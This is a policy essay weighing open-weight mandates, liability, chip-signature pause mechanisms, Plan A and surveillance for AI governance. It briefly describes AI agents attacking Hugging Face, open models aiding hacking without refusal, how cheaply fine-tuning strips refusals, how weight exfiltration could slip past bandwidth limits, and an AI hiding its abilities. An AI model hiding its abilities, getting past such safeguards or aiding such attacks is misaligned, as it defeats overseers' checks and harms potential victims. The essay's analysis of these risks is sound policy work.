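A project with 100 donors who each give $1 would get $10,000, while a project with one donor who gives $100 would get only $100. Buterin acknowledges this can become a popularity contest in which essential but little-known software gets nothing. In his newer scheme, deep funding, jurors compare two projects at a time, and competing AI models extend their judgments to thousands of other projects. These schemes seem well suited to software that helps people defend themselves, but they are unlikely to pay for a frontier model, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

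### What supporters expect from openness

Supporters of openness expect it to increase competition. If several cloud companies can offer the same model, they have to compete on price, and a start-up can adapt the model without paying to train its own. Published research methods help rivals that have enough computing power to train a frontier model but know less about how to do it.

Outsiders could also inspect the models. Researchers can test an open-weight model as often as they like without asking the developer, and can study what happens inside it. If they also had the code and data, they could check whether the developer had trained the model to favour a company or a government.

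An open-source mandate would make users less dependent on a few companies. A hospital with its own copy of a model can keep using it if the developer raises prices or goes bankrupt. *Openness in Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) adds public accountability, education and even security to the benefits, and criticizes many policy debates for considering only the risks.

Anyone who downloads published weights still needs computers to run them. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes. It would need at least seven Nvidia H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. A hospital could rent those, but very few organisations could afford to train a successor, and even they could not rebuild the original model without its training data.

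No one can predict a model's future behaviour from its weights. OpenAI had the weights, code and data of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but it did not foresee the attack. Letting more researchers examine a model would probably uncover more faults, but passing all their tests would not show that the model was safe.

### How far open-weight models trail

Developers already publish powerful models voluntarily, so the effect of a mandate depends on how far these models trail the best closed ones. Since January 2026, they have trailed by an average of four months on an index that Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Epoch AI had earlier estimated three months. The best measurements for hacking come from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the Chinese models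 GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

| What was measured | Period | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Overall ability (Epoch AI) | From January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Hacking (AISI) | Most of 2025 | 6–10 months |
| Hacking (AISI) | Mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | 2026 | About 7 months |

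The four-month average lag may make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. Epoch AI also puts the gap at 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI took eight and a half months to make that improvement. In April 2026 the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, while GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days later, scored 159.4. Their margins of error overlap, so the exact gap is uncertain.

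*How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. It finds that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. But private tests may overstate it, because testers often access open models through outside hosting companies, which may not run them well.

The lag also varies between model generations. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* notes that open-weight developers took more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1 appeared only four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, though it did not fully catch up.

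In August 2026, AISI and its American counterpart tested a newer Chinese model, Kimi K3, on 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The leading American models scored 76.2% on average, and Kimi K3 was far behind, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. It was still the best open-weight model at these tasks. Open-weight models can therefore be a few months behind on ordinary hacking tasks but much further behind on the hardest ones.

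### What a delay of 6 or 12 months would change

Suppose a law required every developer to publish a model's weights d months after releasing it. If open-weight models would otherwise trail closed ones by L months, the law would make weights at each level of ability public L − d months sooner, or no sooner if d was at least L.

| Existing lag | Publication at once | After 6 months | After 12 months |
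|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months (Epoch AI's average) | 4 months sooner | No change | No change |
| 7 months (top of AISI's 2026 range) | 7 months sooner | 1 month sooner | No change |
| 8 months (Epoch AI's average, doubled) | 8 months sooner | 2 months sooner | No change |
| 10 months (top of AISI's 2025 range) | 10 months sooner | 4 months sooner | No change |

A 12-month delay would therefore do little good or harm at present, because by the time a company had to publish its model, anyone could probably download a better one. A six-month delay might matter for the hardest hacking tasks and other abilities where open models lag most.

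The calculation assumes that developers keep publishing good models voluntarily. If the leading Chinese companies stopped, the lag could grow to several years, and a mandate would then limit it to 6 or 12 months. A mandate might also speed up open developers, because some of them probably learn from closed models' answers already and could learn more from the weights.

Lawmakers would also have to decide when the delay begins. If it began when a company released a model, the company could use the model privately for years and never publish it. If it began when training ended, the company might have to publish a model it considered too dangerous to sell. In November 2026, OpenAI was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra until the model met its safety standards. A 12-month delay that began at the end of training could force OpenAI to publish the weights even if the model still didn't meet them. An exemption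 for dangerous models would solve this problem, but somebody would have to decide which models qualified, and companies would have a commercial reason to call their best models dangerous.

### Weights that nobody can recall

The most serious objection to an open-source mandate is that a developer cannot take back a model it has published, whereas it can still publish a closed one later. This matters because developers and testers often learn what a model can do only after its release. If they discover that a closed model can help design a virus, the deployer can block those questions the same day, but if the model is open, everyone who downloaded it still has the version without the block.

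Publication also removes the deployer's other safeguards. Nobody can close a criminal's account or notice that he has asked 500 questions about power stations. Buterin points out that open models have a "speed-bump", since users must fine-tune them to do what their developers trained them to refuse. Kimi K3 lacked even this safeguard in the tests, where it helped with hacking without objecting.

Fine-tuning is not much of an obstacle anyway. Training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token, a fragment of a word. Suppose a criminal trains a model on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, and the model uses 30 billion parameters for each token. This takes

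6 × 30 billion × 10 million = 1.8 × 10^18 operations

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave training runs below 10^22 operations unrestricted. That threshold is more than 5,000 times the number of operations used in this run, so inspectors looking for large training runs would never notice it.

A mandate would weaken any later pause. Suppose the law requires publication six months after release, and an international pause shuts down the world's industrial AI chips in January. By July, every model released before the pause would be public, and anyone with old chips outside the scheme could run and alter it. Lawmakers could suspend the mandate as soon as the pause began, but the models already published would remain available. A court order or a company's kill switch would not affect these copies either.

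### Would defenders keep up?

Defenders can download the models too. A hospital could use one to look for flaws in its own computers without sending confidential records to an AI company, and a small software firm could do the same without asking anyone's permission. But if both sides get the same tool on the same day, the attacker has an advantage. The hospital has to fix every serious flaw, which may mean waiting for a supplier, while the attacker needs only one that is still open.

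A six-month delay could help by letting defenders use the model to find and repair flaws before criminals had their own copy. This is a good reason to prefer delayed publication to immediate publication, but not a reason to mandate publication, since defenders would have even longer if the model never became public. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's warning that the shrinking lag between frontier and open-weight models already leaves defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

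Some defenders would also waste the time. The tour operator in the hotel case ignored a security update for 14 months, longer than either delay. Biological defences would take longer still. Critics told Buterin that better air filtering would take decades to spread, so a year's notice would do little against a model that helped people make viruses.

Defenders of openness can also argue that computing power will still limit the largest misuses, since a company with a million AI agents can do things that a criminal with one server cannot. The limit is much weaker for an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which involved about 700 agents. Suppose, for illustration, that a server with eight chips could run 50 agents at once and that each chip rented for $3 an hour. An attacker would need 14 servers, and renting them for three days would cost about $24,000. Many criminal gangs could afford ten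 times as much. The company renting out the chips might notice the attack and stop it, so monitoring by such companies would become more important. Someone who wanted instructions for making a weapon would need only one copy of the model.

### Liability for a forced release

A court can ask whether a company was careless in choosing to publish a model. Weil thinks Meta could plausibly be liable if it published a model and terrorists used an altered version to build a biological weapon. Blaming Meta would be much harder if the law had forced it to publish. The EU's product liability directive already excuses a manufacturer from liability when complying with a legal requirement made its product defective.

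A legislature could still hold the company responsible for what it did before release. The law might require the company to test the model, warn the government of any dangers it found, and remove the most dangerous biology papers from the training data. These precautions would remain useful after release, and a company that skipped them could owe damages, but one that took them all would owe nothing for misuse that remained possible. Under strict liability, it would have to pay even then, for a risk the government had ordered it to take, and so would have good reason to train weaker models or move abroad.

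The state could accept part of the responsibility and compensate victims of misuse from a public fund. That seems fairer, since the public would also enjoy the benefits of openness. However, a fund would not deter careless development, and no fund could compensate the victims of the largest catastrophes.

Liability also cannot address the harm an open-source release does by speeding up an AI race, so Weil thinks such releases may need direct regulation. He had restrictions in mind, and a mandate would do the opposite, because every leading developer would regularly have to help its closest rivals catch up.

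### Publishing research but not weights

Plan A is meant to provide the benefits of openness without releasing the models. Companies would publish almost all of their algorithms, code and documents, but would keep the weights and some of the training data secret. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* calls this "total research transparency". It argues that leaked weights would help secret projects and criminals, which would not necessarily be fatal but would probably become unacceptable once AI is as capable as the best human experts.

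Companies would do their research in data centres under American and Chinese monitoring. Anyone could buy computing time there, run experiments on unfinished models and ask to see the records. Nobody, including the companies' own researchers, could look at the weights directly. To make theft harder, no more than about one megabyte of data a second could leave each site, and the public would get a copy of everything that left.

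This limit alone would not stop a theft. At a megabyte a second, a thief with the whole connection could copy a one-terabyte model in 12 days. Hiding the model in 1% of the traffic would take more than three years, by which time it would be out of date. The scheme depends on people noticing suspicious traffic among the public copies, which may be difficult if the thief disguises it well.

Supporters of Plan A expect this openness to weaken the race between companies. Many researchers think that current models' reasoning in words people can read helps safety. A company might still develop a model that reasons in a form people can't read, because it fears that a rival will do so first. If everyone could see everyone else's research, no company would have to guess what its rivals were doing, and none could gain a lasting advantage by going first. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan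 also aims to spread power across more companies and countries.

Open research would also make inspection much easier. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post by a METR employee, describes how METR assessed the risks at several AI companies. METR had to justify each question in advance, and the companies could black out parts of the answers. Her friend compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors instead of looking at the blueprints. With open research, outsiders could follow up on things they had not thought to ask about.

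Published methods are as hard to withdraw as published weights, so the scheme does not fully avoid irreversibility. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement points out that Google published the design of the transformer, on which OpenAI and Anthropic later built their success. Sharing a discovery like that could undo much of a slowdown. But someone who downloads a finished model can use it at once, whereas someone who reads about a new method still has to train a model with it, and inspectors have some chance of finding a large training run.

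Secrecy may not protect the methods very well either. The plan estimates that about 67% of progress in algorithms would leak to secret projects under total transparency. About 47% would still leak if the companies worked behind a security barrier and auditors published edited reports, mostly because researchers would remember what they had learned. Reducing the figure to about 14% would require researchers to live on site, cut off from the outside world. The plan's creators call these figures very rough and say they are not security experts. If the figures are about right, ordinary secrecy would keep only another fifth of the progress from rivals, while the public would lose much of its ability to check what companies were doing.

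If a company had to publish embarrassing results, it might avoid testing for bad behaviour, much as the threat of lawsuits can discourage it from looking for dangers. The greater obstacle is political. The METR employee notes that governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable secrets, and that the United States would lose much of its lead over China. She expects a more limited system in which outside auditors, but not the public, see the research. Auditors could catch some of the same dangers, but rivals would learn nothing from them, so this would do little to reduce the power of the leading companies.

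## Whether these designs concentrate or spread authority

Supporters of liability, prepared pauses and open-source mandates often claim that these designs spread authority that a central regulator would concentrate. The table tests that claim by answering the same four questions about each design. Several answers are contested.

| Design | Who can stop whom? | Who is exempt? | Who can appeal? | Who gains market power? |
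|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central regulator | An agency can stop any developer it licenses | Probably the armed forces and some of their suppliers | A developer, in court | Companies that can afford to comply |
| Liability | Courts can make a defendant pay, and sometimes order it to stop | Foreign states, some military suppliers and, in practice, anyone without money | Either side, in a higher court | Large companies and insurers |
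| Weekly chip signature | Any one of three signers can stop every chip with the module | Owners of old, consumer or specially made chips | Nobody, unless a treaty creates a court | Approved chipmakers and owners of exempt chips |
| Treaty between states | The leading governments can stop each other and their own companies | Secret projects, and anything the leading governments agree to leave out | Governments, by negotiating | Companies in the leading countries |
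| Open-source mandate | An official can punish a company for keeping secrets, but nobody can stop users | Probably classified models | A company, in court | Cloud companies, chipmakers and developers that are catching up |

### Judges, juries and insurers

If an agency wrongly refuses a licence, the developer cannot release its model anywhere in the country, whereas a jury in Texas can still decide the next case differently after a jury in Ohio wrongly blames a developer. Courts can also correct a mistaken damages award more easily than a mistaken licence refusal, because a company that wins its appeal doesn't have to pay. If a company wins a licence on appeal after a year, its model may have little commercial value left, because open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by only about four months.

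But lawsuits are harder on small companies. If a case costs $5 million to defend, a start-up with $20 million in revenue spends a quarter of its revenue on lawyers, while a company with $10 billion spends 0.05%. Buterin himself warns against putting liability everywhere, because he wants "the little guy" to be able to innovate without fear of lawsuits. Start-ups have some protection, since claimants prefer to sue companies that can pay. Licensing also favours large companies, but legislators can exempt small developers from licensing more easily than from liability, because people harmed by a small company's model still need someone to sue.

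Compulsory insurance would create another authority. If only three insurers sold the $10 billion of cover that a dangerous model needed, their conditions would work much like the terms of a licence. They might require a developer to run certain tests, keep records of its users or stay out of some markets. An insurer can refuse cover without explanation, whereas an agency normally has to publish its rules and give reasons for its decisions. The developer could try another insurer but might find the same terms, because American antitrust law exempts much of the insurance business and insurers often use the same standard wording.

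A developer with $10 billion to spare might not need an insurer, so insurers would have the most power over smaller companies. Legislators could make insurers give written reasons for their decisions and let developers appeal to a state insurance commissioner, but the commissioner would then start to resemble an AI regulator.

Critics of a central regulator fear that the largest companies will capture it and use it to keep out rivals. Capture can also lead an agency to do too little. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that governments may neglect some risks entirely if they demand very strong evidence before regulating. Industries have often used such demands to delay regulation. Thousands of juries are harder to capture than one agency, but a company can still lobby the legislature that sets the rules juries apply, as the Illinois bill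 to protect developers from lawsuits showed.

### Three signers and a few factories

Buterin's weekly signature treats every chip with the module alike, so a signer can't use it to punish one company or reward another. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) reproduces comments in which Buterin wrote of pause buttons that "some concentrate power far more than others". He partly approved of the button in Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scheme for a joint American and Chinese slowdown. Either government could shut down the other's AI chips but would expect to lose its own in return. He thinks this is much better than letting a few powerful actors cut off people they dislike while exempting themselves.

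A shutdown that treats all chips equally can still cause unequal losses. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) suggests that China might trigger a shutdown if its economy depended less on AI chips than America's did. Buterin's three signers would have even less to lose, because international bodies use few chips. A country with little AI industry could press one of them to withhold its signature until richer countries made some unrelated concession. Companies would have little recourse, because international organisations usually have some immunity in national courts.

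Chipmakers could gain power too. If the law allowed only chips with an approved module, a new chipmaker would need approval before it sold anything, and established companies would probably help write the standard. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) lists Nvidia and China's Huawei among the few companies that can design AI chips. Only a few factories can make them, including those of TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China. These companies already dominate the market, so the module would mostly protect their existing power.

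### Can an army exempt itself?

Most of these designs would probably not constrain armies. Courts can rarely make a foreign state pay, and American law gives military suppliers their own defence against liability. A national agency might have formal authority over the army, but it would answer to the same president who commands the army. An open-source mandate would almost certainly exempt classified models, so an army could use whatever companies published without publishing its own work.

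Rules for companies still affect militaries indirectly, because militaries buy commercial models. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* reports that Elon Musk's xAI agreed to let the American military use its Grok model on classified systems, despite official concerns about its security. Anthropic's Claude is already deeply embedded in the systems of the government and its suppliers. If the threat of lawsuits led Anthropic to make Claude safer for banks, the military's copy would probably become safer too, unless the military ordered a version without the safeguards.

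Buterin designed the weekly signature partly to prevent military exemptions. It would work against an army that used ordinary chips, since nobody could sign for that army's chips alone, at least if the signatures had to be public. But a state that can commission its own chips could have them made without the module that requires a signature. The American and Chinese armies could order such chips at home. India's army would probably struggle to get advanced ones unless the United States, China or Taiwan allowed a factory to make them. So Buterin's claim that all-or-nothing signatures resist exemption seems right for most armies, but not for the two that are furthest ahead in AI.

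A pause would also make exempt chips much more valuable. Suppose an army has 2% of the world's AI computing power on chips without the module, and a pause leaves everyone else with 1%. The army would then control two-thirds of the computing power still running.

Plan A deals with this better, because American and Chinese inspectors would check each other's factories, and each government would have a strong reason to catch the other cheating. According to Alexander, Plan A expects inspectors to find 98.5% of existing chips. It assumes that a government would use the other 1.5% to train a dangerous military AI, and calculates that the government would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage that way.

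However, mutual inspection prevents only the cheating that one side wants to stop. The two governments could agree that each may keep a military reserve, and no third country could do much about it. Governments have behaved this way before, regulating civilian nuclear power strictly while building thousands of nuclear weapons.

### Hanson's warning about pauses

Hanson's *AI pause regs look risky* (2026) argues that a pause would need an authority that keeps growing. He estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year for four years. On this trend, a dangerous project that needs $100 million of computing today would need $100,000 of it in three years. At first, an agreement between the United States and China might cover everyone who could afford the project, but it would soon have to cover many other countries. Inspectors who began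 with specialised data centres would have to inspect ordinary computers too.

Regulators might try to avoid this by controlling only the most powerful systems of the day and lifting controls on older ones. Hanson replies that the more the rules slowed the leading developers, the more other developers would catch up and have to be regulated too.

He also sees no clear line between AI and other software, and regulators have often extended their powers even when neither technology nor public opinion had changed. He therefore thinks an AI agency might end up supervising most software and hardware. Regulation that many nations had to obey would, in effect, require a world government, whereas most global regulators can only scold or nudge. He thinks regulation works best when it responds to specific accidents in an industry that is changing slowly. The Hugging Face break-in was such an accident,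 but AI is still changing very fast.

Plan A's supporters largely accept Hanson's point about costs. Alexander writes that once people can train dangerous AI on the kind of computers a university owns, the two governments will no longer be able to rule out cheating, because anyone could hide a few such computers. This is one reason Plan A aims to finish within a decade or two. The plan also contains a version of the expansion Hanson predicts. If consumer hardware production looked likely to double, as it would by the mid-2030s at current growth rates, governments might limit it through tradable permits or require chips that cannot train AI.

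World government seems less likely than Hanson suggests, because ambitious treaties often collapse. Alexander notes that the START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but the last one expired in 2026, and the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. If an AI treaty failed, however, each government could still keep its register of chips and the means to switch them off.

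Plan A doesn't propose a world government either. Other countries would join as observers with almost no voting power, in return for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth it created. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan gives the United States and China no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company makes a breakthrough that American regulators consider dangerous, and the two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until China agrees to a ban. By contrast, the World Trade Organization has a dispute system so that the stronger country doesn't simply get its way.

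The lack of a procedure is more serious because each government could shut down much of the other's economy. Mutual threats have helped to prevent nuclear war partly because radar can show whether missiles are coming, but a warning about AI might come from a panel of experts who disagree. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, replied that he would welcome a better procedure and that even this loose arrangement would be safer than no arrangement. That may be true, but a government would want to know how disputes would end before it gave a rival the power to shut down its data centres.

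### Would chip rules mean surveillance?

Plan A would require chip factories, their customers and data centres to register with the government and accept inspections. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), Alexander compares this with American rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax, which also require factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspections. Those rules cause paperwork and occasional shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax costs only $14, and most people never notice the inspections. He guesses that Plan A would turn chipmaking from an industry with average regulation into one of the most regulated. The plan would not affect today's phones and laptops, since one Nvidia H100 chip costs about $40,000.

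He adds that the Trump administration introduced several chip controls in January 2026 without much protest. For example, chipmakers must check who their customers are and have an outside laboratory confirm how powerful their chips are.

The comparison with Xanax works well for finding chips but less well for monitoring their use. A drug inspector can count a pharmacy's pills without learning about patients' private lives. According to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, Plan A would put taps on data centres that let governments read what passes between people and AI systems. If most business, politics and personal advice ran through AI, as the plan expects, governments could read a great deal of it.

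The plan protects some users by forbidding companies from keeping their conversations, but this protection covers very little computing power. The limits below are measured in H100 chips.

| Privacy rule | Worldwide limit | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| No conversations kept | 100,000 | 0.0001% |
| Some chance that a conversation is kept | 100 million | 0.1% |
| No such protection | 100 billion | 99.9% |

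Ramez Naam thinks the plan violates at least the spirit of the American constitutional rights to free speech and freedom from unreasonable searches. He accepts that its creators mean well, but calls the proposals authoritarian. He prefers outside audits and a balance of power between companies, citizens and governments. Mowshowitz objects that nobody has explained how such a balance would keep people safe from AI much more capable than they are.

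Kokotajlo answered the objection about surveillance by saying that governments and companies could spy on people more easily without the plan, because fewer companies would have the best AI and the public would know less about them. He also said the plan would still work reasonably well if it protected the privacy of far more people and dropped the ban on new open-weight models. If so, the plan should have included stronger privacy protection from the start.

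Companies already watch some conversations, as Alexander points out. In February 2026, a mass shooter killed eight people in Canada. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account months earlier over posts about gun violence. About a dozen employees had discussed whether to tell the police, but the company decided not to. If the law made developers pay when they failed to report such a user, they would have reason to read more conversations and report more people. Liability can increase surveillance without any government inspector, whereas signers learn nothing from the weekly signature about how anyone uses a chip.

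### Would slowing the race spread power?

Alexander thinks an unregulated race would concentrate power more than Plan A would. One company might win the AI market as Google won internet search, except that its product could do most of the world's work, and the company could collect much of the money people now earn in wages. The government of its country would then merge with the company or seize it, and ordinary people would have little influence in either case.

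Plan A would set a limit on AI ability that rises over time and require companies to publish their research so that others could reach the same limit. Plan A predicts that by 2035, about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leading company's computing power. Without these rules, it expects a race in which only one or two countries would have leading companies, about three in each.

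Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, argues that Plan A would make matters worse by transferring power from companies to governments, because governments rather than companies have usually been responsible for the worst abuses. He also points out that the plan's inspections would catch a country breaking the agreement but not a government abusing its own citizens.

The AI Futures Project argues in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026) that the American government already has most of the powers Krier fears. The president can take control of a company under emergency production laws or use export controls to stop it from releasing a model. Alexander reports that the government temporarily banned Anthropic's Claude Fable because it might help hackers and terrorists, and lifted the ban once the company promised more safeguards. Under Plan A, the public could at least see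 the evidence behind such a decision.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the choice is between Plan A and a government without power over AI, but it is less convincing as evidence that more power would do no harm. One commenter noted that a president who takes over a company today uses up political capital and may lose in court. Shutting down registered data centres with a switch would be easier. One of the plan's creators conceded that it would involve governments more in AI, and that this would be a real disadvantage if they used their role badly.

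Krier and Plan A partly address different kinds of power. Plan A would probably give more companies and countries access to advanced AI than an unregulated race would, but it would also let two governments decide how advanced that AI could become.

Companies also have power because they can use a model before anyone else knows about it. Hashim's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* (2026) quotes the policy analyst Dave Kasten, who says that Anthropic's staff had its powerful Mythos model about a month before the American government heard of it. A duty to publish research would shorten this period of secrecy, but liability would not, because nobody can sue over a model that hasn't yet harmed anyone.

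### Who would enforce openness?

An open-source mandate would give many people access to AI, but an official would still need to check that companies had published everything. To find a hidden training method, the official would need to search a company's code and question its researchers, which is as much access as a licensing agency would have. Unlike a licensing agency, though, an official enforcing a simple mandate could only punish secrecy and could not forbid a model.

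A government could abuse an open-source mandate by making a company that criticises it publish its best model while exempting a friendly company on grounds of national security. Copyleft licences carry less of this risk because copyright owners enforce them in court.

Plan A would combine a duty to publish research with a ban on training new open-weight models after 2030. Alexander admits that the ban is a loss of freedom, though he doubts that companies would give away models that cost $10 billion to train. He also fears that a less idealistic government might pass the ban without the duty to publish, so that the public would lose open-weight models and get nothing in return.

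Even if other countries had advanced AI companies, Americans might not be able to use their products. Alexander notes that foreign companies generally obey when the United States tells them to block American customers. Skilled users can get around such blocks, but most Americans would have only the AI their government allowed.

### How fast danger could arise

People who expect AI to improve slowly have little reason to accept any of these new powers. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, would rather make society more resilient, by giving many defenders good tools, than restrict who can use AI. If one company stops its model from writing fraudulent emails, criminals can use another model, but a good email filter blocks the messages whichever model wrote them. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that restrictions would leave everyone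 dependent on a few companies, so that one company's failure could affect the whole world.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that AI will probably begin to improve itself within 2 to 10 years and quickly reach abilities that Narayanan and Kapoor consider impossible. If that is right, filters and other defences may come too late, and a single company would be much more likely to win the AI race outright.

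Buterin wrote in 2026 that he would side with Plan A's critics if he were sure AI was a normal technology, and move closer to its supporters if he were sure superintelligence would arrive in 2030. Since he finds both views plausible, he puts most of his effort into defences that would help either way, such as secure hardware and protection against pandemics.

He also suggested that both sides agree in advance on events that would justify a slowdown, such as an engineered pandemic or unemployment above 25%. Both could accept this because people who expect slow progress think such events won't happen, while people who fear AI think they will. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would keep the bargain, because people have often ignored warning signs they once said would change their minds. The bargain also works only if a visible disaster comes before an irreversible one, and an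 AI that hid its abilities might not give that warning.

Buterin pointed out in 2025 that spreading AI widely doesn't guarantee that power stays spread out. If attacking is much easier than defending, frightened people may turn to a protector who never gives up power. So weak regulation could also concentrate power if it led to a disaster that made people accept almost any protection.

### Whether a limited power stays limited

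A government may introduce a temporary restriction in good faith and never lift it. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* gives the example of Germany, which ordered its oldest nuclear power stations to shut for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011. They never reopened, and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. Many Germans wanted that result, so officials weren't simply holding on to power. An AI pause might last for the same reason, because few politicians would want to lift it if the public still feared AI when it was due to end.

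Limits on a power are more likely to last if the people who hold the power need those limits. Under Plan A, the United States and China would need to see into each other's data centres, because neither would trust the agreement otherwise. They would not need to protect their citizens' private conversations, and a commenter on *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* asks why they wouldn't agree to leave out that protection. Kokotajlo replies that governments could corrupt the alternatives in the same way. He is right about a licensing agency, because a legislature can extend its powers with a single vote.

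Some limits are harder to remove than others. A court can act only when somebody brings a case, and thousands of judges would have to change their habits before liability became a permit system. The weekly signature contains no serial numbers, so a government that wanted to shut down only its opponents' chips would have to replace the hardware. The two-year limit on a pause is weaker, because it would bind the signers only if designers built it into the chips.
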